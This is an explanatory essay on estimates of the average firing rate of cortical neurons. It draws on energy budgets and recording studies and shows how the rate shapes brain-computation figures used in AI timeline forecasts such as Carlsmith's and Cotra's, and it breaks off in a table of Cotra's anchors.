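# Average cortical firing rates in estimates of the brain's computing power

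## The energy argument for low firing rates

Neurons communicate through spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel down a cell's axon (its output fibre) to synapses, the junctions where it passes signals to other neurons. A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it sends per second, measured in hertz (Hz). Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, assumed an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 Hz. He multiplied it by the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and then by the 1 to 100 floating point operations (FLOP), such as additions and multiplications, that a computer might need for each spike arriving at a synapse. This gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second (FLOP/s) as an estimate of the brain's computing power, a quantity that some researchers have used to forecast when advanced AI will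 arrive. If neurons fire ten times more slowly than he assumed, the estimate falls tenfold.

One way to check the firing rate is to work out how many spikes the brain has enough energy for. When a neuron fires, sodium ions rush in through its membrane, and the cell has to pump them back out using ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. The spike also opens channels at thousands of receiving synapses, and the ions that enter there need pumping out as well. Brain scans show how much glucose the human cortex uses, so knowing how much energy one spike takes makes it possible to calculate how many spikes the cortex can sustain. A big advantage of this method over electrodes is that it covers every neuron, including those that almost never fire. However, the result is only as accurate as the figures for energy use per spike, which come mostly from rodents.

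### The rodent budget

Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, produced the itemized energy estimates that most later work uses. They counted the ions that cross a rodent neuron's membrane at each stage of signalling and converted the count to ATP, at one ATP for every three sodium ions pumped out. For the spike, they calculated the minimum amount of sodium needed to charge the membrane, then multiplied it by four because potassium flows out while sodium flows in, partly cancelling the sodium current, so extra sodium has to enter to compensate. The factor of four came from the squid giant axon, and later work overturned it.

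By the paper's count, sending one spike through a rodent neuron uses 3.84 × 10⁸ ATP molecules. The transmitter release that follows and the currents in the receiving neurons use another 3.28 × 10⁸. Both figures are quoted in *ATP usage on signaling in rodents*, an entry in BioNumbers, an online database of biological measurements.

Attwell and Laughlin used a firing rate of 4 Hz to calculate their energy budget, the highest of the mean rates available to them. At 4 Hz, spikes use 47% of the signalling energy, and the effects of the transmitter glutamate on receiving cells use 34%. Maintaining the resting potential (the voltage across a neuron's membrane when it isn't firing) uses another 13%, and recycling glutamate uses 3%. Each additional spike per second would increase signalling energy use by about a fifth of the 4 Hz total.

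Estimated energy use at an average firing rate of 4 Hz totals 30 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute, and measured use in rat cortex is 33 to 50. Rat cortex therefore uses enough energy to support that rate. This doesn't establish that its neurons do fire at 4 Hz, because the measured total also includes energy for housekeeping such as protein synthesis, and estimates of that energy vary by a factor of two.

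### Lennie's calculation for humans

In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) instead took the cortex's energy use as known and calculated the average firing rate from it.

Lennie first had to recalculate the energy used per spike, because human cortex is thicker than rodent cortex and its neurons are more spread out, with longer branches. He took the average human neuron to have 100 mm of axon within the grey matter and 10 mm of dendrites, 2.5 times the rodent lengths, and 17,500 synapses. He assumed that half of the spikes arriving at a synapse release no transmitter. On these figures, a spike uses 2.4 × 10⁹ ATP molecules, 3.3 times as many as in a rat. Currents at the receiving synapses use 52% of that energy, and conducting the spike along the axon uses 33%.

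The rest is subtraction and division:

1. The cortex weighs about 475 g and burns 0.40 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute. At 30 ATP per glucose molecule, that yields 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP per minute.
2. Drugs that block the sodium-potassium pump cut energy use by about half, so the pump gets 1.7 × 10²¹.
3. Resting potentials in neurons and in glia (the brain's supporting cells) take 1.3 × 10²¹ of the pump's share.
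4. That leaves 3.9 × 10²⁰ ATP per minute for spikes.

Pumping out the ions from one spike costs 2.2 × 10⁹ ATP, and the cortex has 1.9 × 10¹⁰ neurons. So:

3.9 × 10²⁰ ÷ (60 × 2.2 × 10⁹ × 1.9 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 0.16 spikes per second

An average of 0.16 Hz is one spike per neuron about every six seconds. If active neurons fire at 50 Hz and all others stay silent, only 1 neuron in 312 can be active at any moment.

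The switch from 2.4 × 10⁹ to 2.2 × 10⁹ is not an error, because Lennie was dividing up only the energy used by the pump, and the higher figure also includes transmitter release and recycling. AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015), a page from a project that researches AI forecasting, treats the switch as a small error.

### How firm is 0.16 Hz?

Lennie's supplement changes the premises one at a time. The main results are these:

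| Premise | Lennie's value | Changed to | Rate (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump's share of energy | 50% | 40% | 0.02 |
| Pump's share of energy | 50% | 60% | 0.30 |
| Glucose use (µmol/g/min) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Thickness of axons and dendrites | as in rodents | 25% thicker | 0.26 |
| Neurons per mm³ | 40,000 | 20,000 | 0.23 |
| Spikes that fail at a synapse | 50% | 80% | 0.24 |
| Spikes that fail at a synapse | 50% | 20% | 0.12 |
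| Axons with insulating myelin | none | all | 0.18 |

He concludes that no single uncertainty has a large effect on the rate. That is fair in absolute terms, because every row of the table gives a rate far below the 10 Hz that someone might have expected cortical neurons to average. But Carlsmith's calculation multiplies by the rate, so ratios matter there, and the rates in the table range from 0.02 to 0.51 Hz, a factor of about 25.

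The subtraction in step 4 gives the energy for spikes as a small difference between two large numbers, so a modest error in either number causes a large error in the result. On Lennie's figures, a pump share of 38% would leave no energy for spikes, and neither would a glucose figure a quarter lower than his. Cutting the energy for resting potentials by 10% would raise the estimated firing rate by a third. Lennie calls his figure for that energy one of his less firm inputs. He assumed that neurons leak less current than most experiments had found, and leakier neurons would need more energy at rest, leaving less for spikes.

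He also worked out a deliberately favourable case. He assumed that only a quarter of spikes release transmitter at a given synapse, a quarter of axons have myelin, axons and dendrites are 25% thicker (and so shorter in total, with less membrane to charge), glucose use is 0.50, and the pump takes 60%. Together, these five changes raise the rate to 0.94 Hz.

The figure of 0.94 Hz is not a ceiling, though it falls just under Carlsmith's upper value of 1 Hz. The case behind it is generous because it requires five independent errors in the same direction, one of which conflicts with Lennie's own sources, which put synaptic failures below 20% when spikes are infrequent. But it doesn't use the most extreme value for every input. The highest glucose figure in Lennie's supplement is 0.60, and using it would push the rate above 1 Hz even if each spike still required the full amount of energy. Lennie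 also didn't know in 2003 that mammalian spikes use less energy than squid spikes.

### Driven visual cortex and the whole-brain limit

Lennie also estimates the firing rate from the change in energy use when part of the cortex becomes more active. Glucose use in human visual cortex rises by about 50% between darkness and a rich flickering display. If visual neurons were silent in the dark, he calculates, this increase would support an average rate of 0.80 Hz. He also tries a resting rate of 3 Hz, the mean that he and his co-workers recorded from 230 visual neurons in lightly anaesthetised macaques. Baseline energy use is then higher, so a 50% rise supports a larger increase in firing, of 2 Hz, for a total of 5 Hz. He thinks the lower estimate is more probable because electrodes tend to find the active cells.

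Flicker is an extreme stimulus, and ordinary mental work changes energy use far less. Schölvinck, Howarth and Attwell (2008), in *The cortical energy needed for conscious perception*, calculated from recordings in primates that perceiving a movement or a change in a vibration alters local energy use by less than 6%. Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025), in *The metabolic costs of cognition*, estimated that goal-directed thinking raises energy use by 5%. Such small changes would imply that resting and working firing rates are nearly the same only if spikes used a large share of the energy. In Lennie's budget, their share is so small that 5% more energy would support about 40% more spikes.

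His firmest result is an upper limit on the average firing rate. The cortex accounts for 44% of the brain's glucose use. If its neurons averaged 1.8 Hz, the cortex alone would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. With the favourable estimates of energy use, that threshold rises to 3.1 Hz. This calculation adds the energy used by extra spikes to a measured total, so it depends mainly on the energy per spike and is hardly affected by the delicate subtraction. It therefore rules out an average of 10 Hz across the human cortex, even if the 0.16 Hz estimate is wrong.

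### Why later budgets come out higher

The first big correction was to the squid factor. In 2009, Alle and colleagues found that certain fibres in the hippocampus take in only about 1.3 times the theoretical minimum of sodium per spike. Alle cautioned in The Scientist's *Neurons don't waste energy* that the team had shown this in one axon and others needed checking. The same year, Carter and Bean found a factor of 1.24 in cortical pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex.

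In *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012) lowered the rodent budget's factor for excess sodium entry during a spike from 4 to 1.24. This cut the estimated energy for generating and conducting spikes by 69% and reduced its share of signalling energy from 47% to 21%, with half now going to receptors on the receiving cells. They still assumed a firing rate of 4 Hz, so the paper updates the energy per spike but doesn't provide a new estimate of the rate. Applying the correction to Lennie's calculation raises the estimated rate from 0.16 Hz to about 0.22 Hz. The increase is modest because synapses account for more than half of the energy used per spike in humans, and the correction doesn't change that portion.

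In *Evaluating the gray and white matter energy budgets of human brain function* (2018), Yu, Herman and colleagues raised the estimate much more, to about 1.2 Hz for the awake human cortex. This is roughly a quarter of the rat rate and more than seven times Lennie's figure. They built separate energy budgets for human and rat cells and compared them with measurements from carbon-13 spectroscopy, a scanning method that can track how fast the brain recycles glutamate.

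The factor of seven comes from disagreement over how much energy goes to signalling. The energy needed for each synaptic signal hardly contributes, since Jamadar and colleagues give 1.58 × 10⁹ ATP per second for an excitatory neuron's synaptic transmission at 1 Hz, which is more than Lennie's 1.2 × 10⁹. Lennie attributes about 13% of the cortex's energy to spikes and all their consequences, 38% to resting potentials, and most of the rest to functions unrelated to signalling. The breakdown of grey matter that Jamadar and colleagues report attributes 70% to signalling, the same share as Yu and colleagues give, with 20% for resting potentials and 11% for housekeeping. With the 70% share and Howarth's lower energy per spike, Lennie's calculation also gives about 1.2 Hz.

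Lennie's estimate of the share of energy spent on spiking may be too low. Howarth and colleagues note that estimates of housekeeping's share range from 25% for rodent cortical grey matter to 50% for the whole brain. A whole-brain figure will overstate housekeeping in the cortex because it includes white matter, the long-distance cabling, where signalling takes only 18% of the energy according to Jamadar and colleagues. With housekeeping at 25% and Lennie's other figures unchanged, the average firing rate comes to about 0.5 Hz.

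The remaining gap comes mostly from the energy used to maintain resting potentials, which Lennie scaled up from rats by membrane area. MIT researchers have since compared neurons across mammals and found that human neurons have a much lower density of ion channels than expected for their size. With fewer channels, fewer ions should leak and need pumping back, leaving more energy for spikes, so this too suggests a higher firing rate. However, the human tissue came from epilepsy surgery and may not be typical.

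The 1.2 Hz figure also has a weakness. Spectroscopy measures chemistry rather than spikes, and converting glutamate recycling into spikes requires assumptions about how many synapses a spike reaches and how often they respond.

Estimates from other metabolic data land in the same region:

- Karbowski (2012), in *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains*, fitted a model to glucose use and synapse density in developing rats, cats, monkeys and humans. The inferred rates run from 0 to 2.3 Hz and average about 1 Hz. The fit is rough, and in places it assigns synapses slightly more than all the energy available.
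- Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, found that glucose use per neuron varies by only 40% across six species of rodents and primates, humans included. If a human neuron has about a rat neuron's income and pays 3.3 times as much per spike, a rat rate of 4 Hz translates to about 1.2 Hz, or less once one charges for costlier resting potentials.
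- Simões, Andrade and colleagues (2025), in *Allometric scaling of brain activity explained by avalanche criticality*, cite 1.15 Hz for excitatory neurons in resting humans and 4.3 Hz in rats, and offer a theory of why larger brains fire less. Activity spreads through their simulated networks in cascades, and firing per neuron falls as the network grows. It falls much faster than in real brains, however: total activity in the simulations grows with neuron number to the power 0.37 or 0.46, against 0.86 for primates. The theory gets the direction right and is no help with the size of the human rate.

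These are not independent votes for 1 Hz. Most of them reuse the same rodent prices or the same few measurements of glucose use.

Two other corrections would raise the estimated energy per spike. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a review, accepts the lower estimate but warns that earlier budgets may have underestimated the energy needed to recycle the vesicles that hold transmitter. Release and recycling account for only 9% of the energy per spike in Lennie's budget, so even doubling them would lower an estimate such as Yu's by less than a tenth. Hasenstaub, Otte and colleagues (2010), in *Metabolic cost as a unifying principle governing neuronal biophysics*, showed that cells built to fire fast use more energy for each spike. In their model, doubling a cell's maximum firing rate from 100 to 200 Hz by the more efficient of two methods roughly doubled the energy per spike. Lennie treated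 every cortical neuron as a pyramidal cell, so he underestimated the energy used by the fast-firing inhibitory cells, which are a minority.

### One budget for synapses and spikes

Carlsmith's calculation multiplies the average firing rate by the number of synapses, and energy limits the two jointly. Lennie's inputs imply 3.3 × 10¹⁴ synapses in the cortex (7 × 10⁸ per mm³ in 475,000 mm³). With that many synapses, a rate of 0.16 Hz gives about 5 × 10¹³ spikes through synapses per second, counting a spike once for each synapse it reaches, and 0.94 Hz gives 3 × 10¹⁴.

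Someone who prefers a higher synapse count cannot simply keep the rate and multiply. On Lennie's prices, a spike costs the pump about 1.0 × 10⁹ ATP for the axon, cell body and dendrites, plus 69,000 ATP for every synapse it reaches. The pump has 3.4 × 10⁸ ATP per neuron per second to spend on spikes, so a neuron with S synapses can afford:

rate = 3.4 × 10⁸ ÷ (1.0 × 10⁹ + 69,000 × S)

| Synapses per neuron | Synapses in cortex | Affordable rate (Hz) | Spikes through synapses per second |
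|---|---|---|---|
| 8,750 | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 0.21 | 3.6 × 10¹³ |
| 17,500 (Lennie) | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ | 0.16 | 5 × 10¹³ |
| 30,000 | 5.7 × 10¹⁴ | 0.11 | 6.4 × 10¹³ |
| 52,600 | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 0.07 | 7.4 × 10¹³ |

Multiplying the number of synapses by six only doubles the number of spikes through synapses. The total stays below 10¹⁴ no matter how many synapses are added, unless more energy is available for spiking or synapses use less energy.

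Anatomists have not settled how many synapses a cortical neuron has. *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026) cites an estimate of at least 30,000 on each pyramidal neuron in the upper layers of human cortex, which would lower Lennie's rate to 0.11 Hz if it held for all neurons. But Wildenberg and colleagues reconstructed 107 macaque and 81 mouse neurons from visual cortex and found two to five times fewer synapses on the macaque cells, according to the University of Chicago's *UChicago, Argonne study finds mouse neurons have two to five times more synapses* (2021). Lennie had assumed that human neurons have more synapses than rat neurons. If the macaque pattern extends to humans, each spike uses less energy than he thought and the rate can be higher, but each spike also reaches fewer synapses.

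The top of Carlsmith's range is 10¹⁵ synapses at 1 Hz. On Lennie's figures, each arriving spike uses about 80,000 ATP, including transmitter release and recycling. At 10¹⁵ arrivals per second, synapses would use 4.8 × 10²¹ ATP per minute, which is 40% more than the cortex's entire supply, not counting the energy needed for axons and resting potentials. Even if these synapses were spread over the whole brain, they would use about three fifths of its energy.

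Even if synaptic processes get 61% of the cortex's energy, one of the larger modern estimates (from Jamadar and colleagues), the cortex has enough energy for only about 4 × 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses per second. Reaching 10¹⁵ would require both the highest published glucose figure and synapses that fail to transmit three spikes in four. If synapses fail to transmit only 20% of spikes, which Lennie's sources treat as an upper limit for infrequent spikes, each arriving spike uses more energy and the total drops below 3 × 10¹⁴.

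## What recordings show and which neurons they miss

Recording spikes from individual neurons avoids uncertain ATP calculations, but every recording method reaches only some neurons. Their average firing rate matches the cortical average only if they are a representative sample. For most of the field's history they weren't, because the standard electrode over-represents active cells.

### How each method selects neurons

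The traditional tool for recording from neurons is a thin metal electrode that sits outside the cells and picks up a small voltage change whenever a neuron near its tip fires. The experimenter pushes it slowly through the cortex until clear spikes appear, then stops and records. This method is likely to miss a neuron that fires once a minute, because the electrode can move past it before it fires.

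Levenstein and Okun (2022), in *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking*, argue that fast-firing neurons are uncommon, since experimenters have to search for spikes with the electrode. They estimate that an electrode detects spikes from up to about 50 micrometres away and that hundreds of neurons lie within that distance. Their neuron count seems too high, because the density of 92,000 neurons per cubic millimetre that Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues (2013) use for mouse cortex in *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* gives about 48 neurons in a sphere of that radius. The argument still works with 48, since an electrode among 48 fast-firing neurons would pick up spikes wherever it stopped.

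Silicon probes carry many recording contacts on one shaft, and researchers insert them without searching for active cells. Software then sorts the spikes by shape and assigns them to neurons. This reduces the bias toward active cells, especially when the probe stays in place for hours or days. However, a neuron that never fires still cannot be detected, and one that fires only a few times is hard to separate from its neighbours.

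In cell-attached (juxtacellular) recording, the experimenter finds a neuron by lowering a glass pipette until its electrical resistance rises, which means that the tip has met a cell membrane. This works whether or not the cell is firing. The drawbacks are that each pipette records one cell at a time, recordings are hard to sustain for long, and the experimenter often can't tell what type of cell it is.

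Calcium imaging uses a fluorescent indicator that brightens when calcium enters an active neuron. A microscope shows silent cells as well as active ones, so in principle this method is the least biased toward active neurons. However, Levenstein and Okun note that current indicators can't resolve single spikes, which makes imaging better at ranking neurons by activity than at measuring their rates. Brain tissue also scatters light strongly, so the upper layers of the cortex are the easiest to image, and these layers have the lowest firing rates.

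### The mean and the typical neuron

The best-known cell-attached study, *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex* (Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador, 2008), analysed 145 neurons from 24 awake rats. Between sounds, the median firing rate was 2.8 Hz and the mean was 4.9 Hz. Half of the spikes came from 23 neurons, 16% of the sample, while some others fired less than once in 100 seconds. During and just after a tone, the median was slightly lower, at 2.0 to 2.7 Hz, but the mean rose to 5.4 to 7.0 Hz because a few cells responded strongly.

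The rates roughly followed a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms formed a bell curve. In such a population the mean is always above the median, by a factor that depends only on the spread:

mean = median × exp(σ² ÷ 2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithms of the rates. With a median of 0.3 Hz and a σ of 1.5, the mean is 0.3 × 3.08, or about 0.9 Hz. About 77% of the neurons in this population fire more slowly than the mean, and the fastest 7% produce half the spikes. If σ were 2, the same median would give a mean of 2.2 Hz.

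Carlsmith's calculation includes all the spikes that arrive at synapses, so it requires the mean firing rate. Using the rate of a typical neuron from this example would underestimate the computation by a factor of three.

Strictly, the calculation should use a mean that weights each neuron by its number of outgoing synapses. Suppose that 15% of neurons fire at 5 Hz and the rest at 0.3 Hz. The plain mean is 1.0 Hz. The weighted mean is 1.5 Hz if the fast cells have twice as many outgoing synapses as the slow ones, and 0.7 Hz if they have half as many. Cell type therefore matters, because inhibitory cells may form a different number of synapses from pyramidal cells. In the rat study, the seven most responsive neurons all had narrow spikes, which suggests that many of them were inhibitory.

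Skewed firing rates also make small samples likely to err in the opposite direction from the electrode's bias. If 7% of neurons produce half the spikes, a random sample of 12 neurons has a 44% chance of including none of that 7%. Small cell-attached studies will therefore often underestimate the mean, even though they select cells without bias.

The inequality in firing rates mostly persists over time. In *Preconfigured, skewed distribution of firing rates in the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex*, Mizuseki and Buzsáki (2013) found that rates had a lognormal-like distribution in every brain state they examined, and that neurons that fired quickly or slowly in one state or environment tended to do the same in others. Buzsáki and Mizuseki (2014) review such findings in *The log-dynamic brain* and describe similar skews in every cortical region studied up to then, with average rates that span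 at least four orders of magnitude.

Yassin, Benedetti and colleagues (2010), in *An Embedded Subnetwork of Highly Active Neurons in the Neocortex*, looked for highly active neurons using mice whose neurons make a fluorescent protein some hours after a period of high activity. The protein labelled about 15% of the cells in layers 2 and 3, near the top of the cortex. In anaesthetised mice, the team recorded 12 pairs of neurons, each with one labelled and one unlabelled cell. The labelled cells averaged 0.25 Hz and the unlabelled ones 0.099 Hz, which gives about 0.12 Hz when the two groups are weighted by their share of the cells in these layers. In brain slices, six of 58 tested pairs of labelled cells were directly connected, compared with none of the 104 other pairs from these mice, so the active cells seem to form a network that sustains its own activity.

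### Layers and brain states

A rate of 0.12 Hz is close to Lennie's 0.16 Hz, but it comes from the quietest part of the cortex in an anaesthetised animal. *Experimental evidence for sparse firing in the neocortex* (Barth and Poulet, 2012), a review of sensory cortex, concludes that firing is highest in the middle and deep layers and much sparser in the upper ones, where some cells are silent. The upper cells still receive plenty of input, and their voltages fluctuate constantly but seldom far enough to trigger a spike.

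Three more sets of measurements show how much firing rates depend on cortical layer and the animal's state. *Response Adaptation in Barrel Cortical Neurons Facilitates Stimulus Detection* covers 66 neurons in the whisker area of mice anaesthetised with urethane. *Multiscale model of primary motor cortex circuits* compares a simulation with recordings from awake, resting mice. For *Activities of visual cortical and hippocampal neurons co-fluctuate in freely moving rats*, researchers recorded 681 neurons with tetrodes (bundles of four wires) and included only cells that were active as the rat ran.

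| Cortex and state | Measure | Upper layers (Hz) | Layer 4 (Hz) | Deep layers (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse whisker cortex, anaesthetised (Yassin's pairs) | mean | 0.10 and 0.25 | – | – |
| Mouse whisker cortex, anaesthetised (urethane) | mean | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Mouse motor cortex, awake and resting | median | 0.3 | – | 3.2 and 4.6 |
| Rat visual cortex, moving freely | median | 3.2 | 10.2 | 2.9 |

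The two deep-layer figures for motor cortex are for two types of pyramidal cell in the lower part of layer 5. The motor and visual cortex figures are medians, so the means are probably higher.

The ranking of layers by firing rate varies between studies. In the rat visual cortex, layer 4 had the highest rate, whereas *Layer-Specific Physiological Features and Interlaminar Interactions in the Primary Visual Cortex* reports the highest rate in layer 5 in mice. Hromádka's team found no significant differences except in layer 2, which was slower. The upper layers fired slowly in most of these studies, so a survey confined to them will tend to underestimate the mean for the full depth of the cortex.

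Anaesthesia lowers many of the published rates, so rates below 1 Hz in anaesthetised animals are weak evidence for a waking average below 1 Hz. In the mouse visual cortex, deep-layer neurons also fired more during waking than during non-REM sleep. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry*, published in January 2026, still takes its reference rates from anaesthetised rats and uses recordings from awake mice as a second check.

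### Are nine in ten neurons silent?

If electrodes miss silent neurons, the measured average firing rate could be corrected to include them. For example, if the recorded cells average 5 Hz and nine in ten neurons are silent and missed, every ten neurons produce a total of 5 spikes per second, so the true mean is 0.5 Hz. If the missed neurons instead fire at up to 0.1 Hz, the mean is at most 0.59 Hz.

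The figure of nine in ten comes from a review by Shoham and colleagues, who called the undetected cells the "dark matter" of neuroscience. They estimated how many neurons lie close enough to an electrode for their spikes to register, compared this with how many neurons experimenters detect, and inferred that at least 90% are silent. They also warned that the proportion may vary widely between brain regions and experimental preparations. Marblestone and colleagues make a narrower claim, that possibly up to 90% of neurons of some types are silent in some areas.

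The weak point of the inference is that a neuron can go undetected without being silent. Its spikes may be too few, or too similar to its neighbours', for the experimenter to separate them. Definitions of "silent" also differ. Marblestone and colleagues apply the word to cells that fire less than once every 10 seconds, and Levenstein and Okun apply it to cells that fire less than once every 100 seconds. In the lognormal population above, with a median of 0.3 Hz, 23% of neurons are silent by the first definition and 1% by the second.

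Other researchers call a neuron silent if it doesn't respond to the stimuli in an experiment. Discover's *Silent Neurons* points out that a wider range of stimuli might include one that activates it. Unresponsive neurons can also fire spontaneously. Half of the neurons tested in the rat auditory cortex showed no significant response to any of the sounds, but every neuron in the sample fired.

Cell-attached recordings test the claim most directly, and they don't support a figure of 90% for the cortex as a whole. Levenstein and Okun cite recordings by O'Connor and colleagues from the whisker cortex of awake mice, in which 14 of 106 neurons, or 13%, fired less than once in 100 seconds. They estimate from these data that about a quarter of the neurons fire faster than 10 Hz, which alone would put the mean above 2.5 Hz. The curve they fit to the non-silent cells has a mean of 8.5 Hz, or about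 7.4 Hz with the silent 13% included. They call the dark matter problem a "non-problem" because most of the supposedly missing neurons simply fire slowly.

Hromádka's study could have missed more silent neurons, because it excluded glia, which don't fire, by including only cells that fired at least once. Even so, lowering the mean from 4.9 Hz to 1 Hz would require adding about 565 silent neurons to the 145 in the sample, making 80% of the total silent.

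For silicon probes, the correction is much smaller than tenfold. Levenstein and Okun report that Neuropixels-type probes, which have hundreds of contacts, isolate about half the neurons expected within range from anatomical estimates. The recordings also contain unsorted spikes, amounting to 20–50% of the number assigned to single neurons. If the missing half produced all of these, then twice as many neurons produced 1.2 to 1.5 times as many spikes, and the true mean is 60–75% of the recorded one. A probe average of 5 Hz would become 3 to 3.8 Hz.

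A tenfold correction could still be right for some older recordings made with single metal electrodes, particularly in the upper layers. Applying it to cell-attached data would be a mistake, because cell-attached recording already samples quiet cells.

### How AI Impacts reached 0.1 to 2 Hz

AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* (2015) combines the tenfold correction with Lennie's energy budget. Its range of 0.1 to 2 Hz is for the whole brain, though people often use such figures for the cortex.

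In recordings, visually responsive neurons fired at an average of about 3 to 4 Hz in anaesthetised cats and 14 to 18 Hz in awake macaques. An earlier study had found about 9 Hz in unanaesthetised cats. AI Impacts divides these rates by ten to allow for silent neurons, which gives 0.3 to 1.8 Hz.

Its energy-based estimate starts from Lennie's 0.16 Hz for the cortex and assumes that energy use is proportional to volume times firing rate. The cortex has about 80% of the brain's volume but uses 44% of its energy, so the estimated whole-brain rate is 0.16 × 0.8 ÷ 0.44, or 0.29 Hz. Starting from 1 Hz instead gives 1.8 Hz.

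The two results overlap, which AI Impacts treats as some confirmation, though it calls both lines of reasoning relatively weak. The overlap depends heavily on dividing the recorded rates by ten. Without that division, the rates are 3 to 18 Hz. Dividing by two, as the anatomical count for silicon probes might suggest, gives 1.5 to 9 Hz. The right divisor for these recordings is probably larger than two, because the researchers used only cells that responded to visual stimuli, but the recordings don't establish that it is ten.

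The scaling from cortex to whole brain is also doubtful because it attributes all of the brain's energy use to spikes. In Lennie's own budget, spikes and their consequences account for only about 13% of the cortex's energy use. A region could use more energy per gram because it needs more for resting potentials or housekeeping, even if its neurons fire no faster.

### Why rodents' neurons fire faster than the human energy budget allows

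The best recordings from awake rodents give averages of about 5 to 7 Hz, far above 0.16 Hz and well above 1 Hz. Most of this gap could be a difference between species, since rat cortex has enough energy for faster firing. Attwell and Laughlin's figures imply that even 7 Hz would require about 48 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute, just under the measured maximum of 50, though this would leave almost nothing for basic cell maintenance. Later estimates of the energy per spike are lower, which would leave more.

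Dividing the rodent averages by 3.3, because a human spike uses more energy, gives roughly 1.5 to 2.2 Hz. This is closer to Yu and colleagues' estimate of 1.2 Hz for awake human cortex than to Lennie's, and slightly above the top of Carlsmith's range. The result would be lower if human neurons also use more energy at rest.

Task and location could account for some of the remainder. O'Connor's mice were using their whiskers to locate objects while the researchers recorded from the whisker cortex, and a tone raised the mean rate in the rat auditory cortex by up to 43%. An average over the whole cortex includes many areas that have little to do with the task. Spike sorting can also raise the apparent rate by merging two neurons into one, or lower it by missing the smaller spikes in a rapid burst.

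Recordings from human patients have so far complicated the species question instead of settling it. Buzsáki and Mizuseki compared Hromádka's rat data with several other data sets. The distribution of firing rates across all the rat neurons was very similar to those from monkeys and from patients with metal electrodes in various cortical areas. Without the seven fastest-firing cells, the rat distribution was almost identical to that of 190 excitatory neurons in the temporal lobe of sleeping humans, recorded with a grid of fine electrodes called a Utah array.

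Human neurons would then appear to fire about as fast as rat neurons, but the comparison is uneven because the human electrodes can miss quiet neurons that a pipette would find. If the recorded human cells also averaged 4.9 Hz and the missed neurons were silent, the electrodes would have to have missed about three quarters of all neurons for the true mean to be 1.2 Hz, and 97% for it to be 0.16 Hz.

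## What the number does in forecasts of AI timelines

Lennie's 0.16 Hz and the 1.2 Hz of Yu and colleagues differ by a factor of about seven and a half. The effect of this difference on a forecast of advanced AI depends on how the forecaster uses the brain's FLOP/s. Early forecasters compared the brain with the computer that would run an AI. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, instead used the brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI.

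### Waiting for hardware to match the brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil based their forecasts of human-level AI mainly on when an affordable computer would match the brain's computing power. In 1998 Moravec estimated that power without using a firing rate. He took the computation a computer needs to do the retina's work, scaled it up to the whole brain, and got about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He expected cheap computers to reach that speed in the 2020s.

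Kurzweil's calculation in a 2001 essay looks more like Carlsmith's. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2023. Unlike Carlsmith, he counted 200 calculations a second for every connection, whether or not a spike arrives. If he had counted only arriving spikes, at a mean rate of 1 Hz, his total would have been 200 times lower. Assuming computing power per dollar doubled every year, his date would then have been almost eight years earlier.

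AI timeline forecasts based on the brain's computing power are sensitive to the assumed firing rate because, in these forecasts, only falling hardware prices close the gap between the computing power people can afford and the estimate for the brain. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, a tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the forecast date by 8.3 years.

The usual objection is that hardware is useless without the right software. Carlsmith notes that both men recognised this and that Moravec responded by calling computer power the "pacing factor" for AI. By 2020 Moravec's claim was hard to maintain. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and on his figures about $100,000 of graphics chips already supplied that much, though memory would have cost extra. Yet no AI of the time came close to human abilities.

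In machine learning, much of the difficulty of getting the software is reflected in the computation needed to train it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times more.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated the computation needed to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She then estimated when a developer could afford that much computation. According to Epoch AI's guide to the method, *Grokking Bioanchors*, the method treats computation as the key bottleneck, so it uses the date when training becomes affordable as a proxy for the date when the AI arrives.

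Cotra centred her distribution for the brain on 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. She assumed that a transformative model would need about ten times as much, 10¹⁶, given how sophisticated the AI designs of 2020 seemed to be. For the anchors to which she gave most weight, training computation follows from a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^0.8

F is the FLOP that the model performs per second of experience. H is the horizon, roughly how many seconds of experience the model goes through before it gets useful feedback. The number of data points is K × P^0.8, where K is a constant and P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. If F is 10¹⁶, the horizon is 32 seconds and the number of data points is her median of 22 trillion, the total is 10¹⁶ × 32 × 2.2 × 10¹³, or about 10³¹ FLOP.

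Her six anchors differ in what they borrow from biology:

| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Weight | If the brain's FLOP/s were ten times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: a brain's computation up to age 32, times 1,000 | 10²⁷ | 5% | 10 times less |
| Neural network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³¹ | 20% | about 60 times less |
| Neural network, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | about 60 times less |
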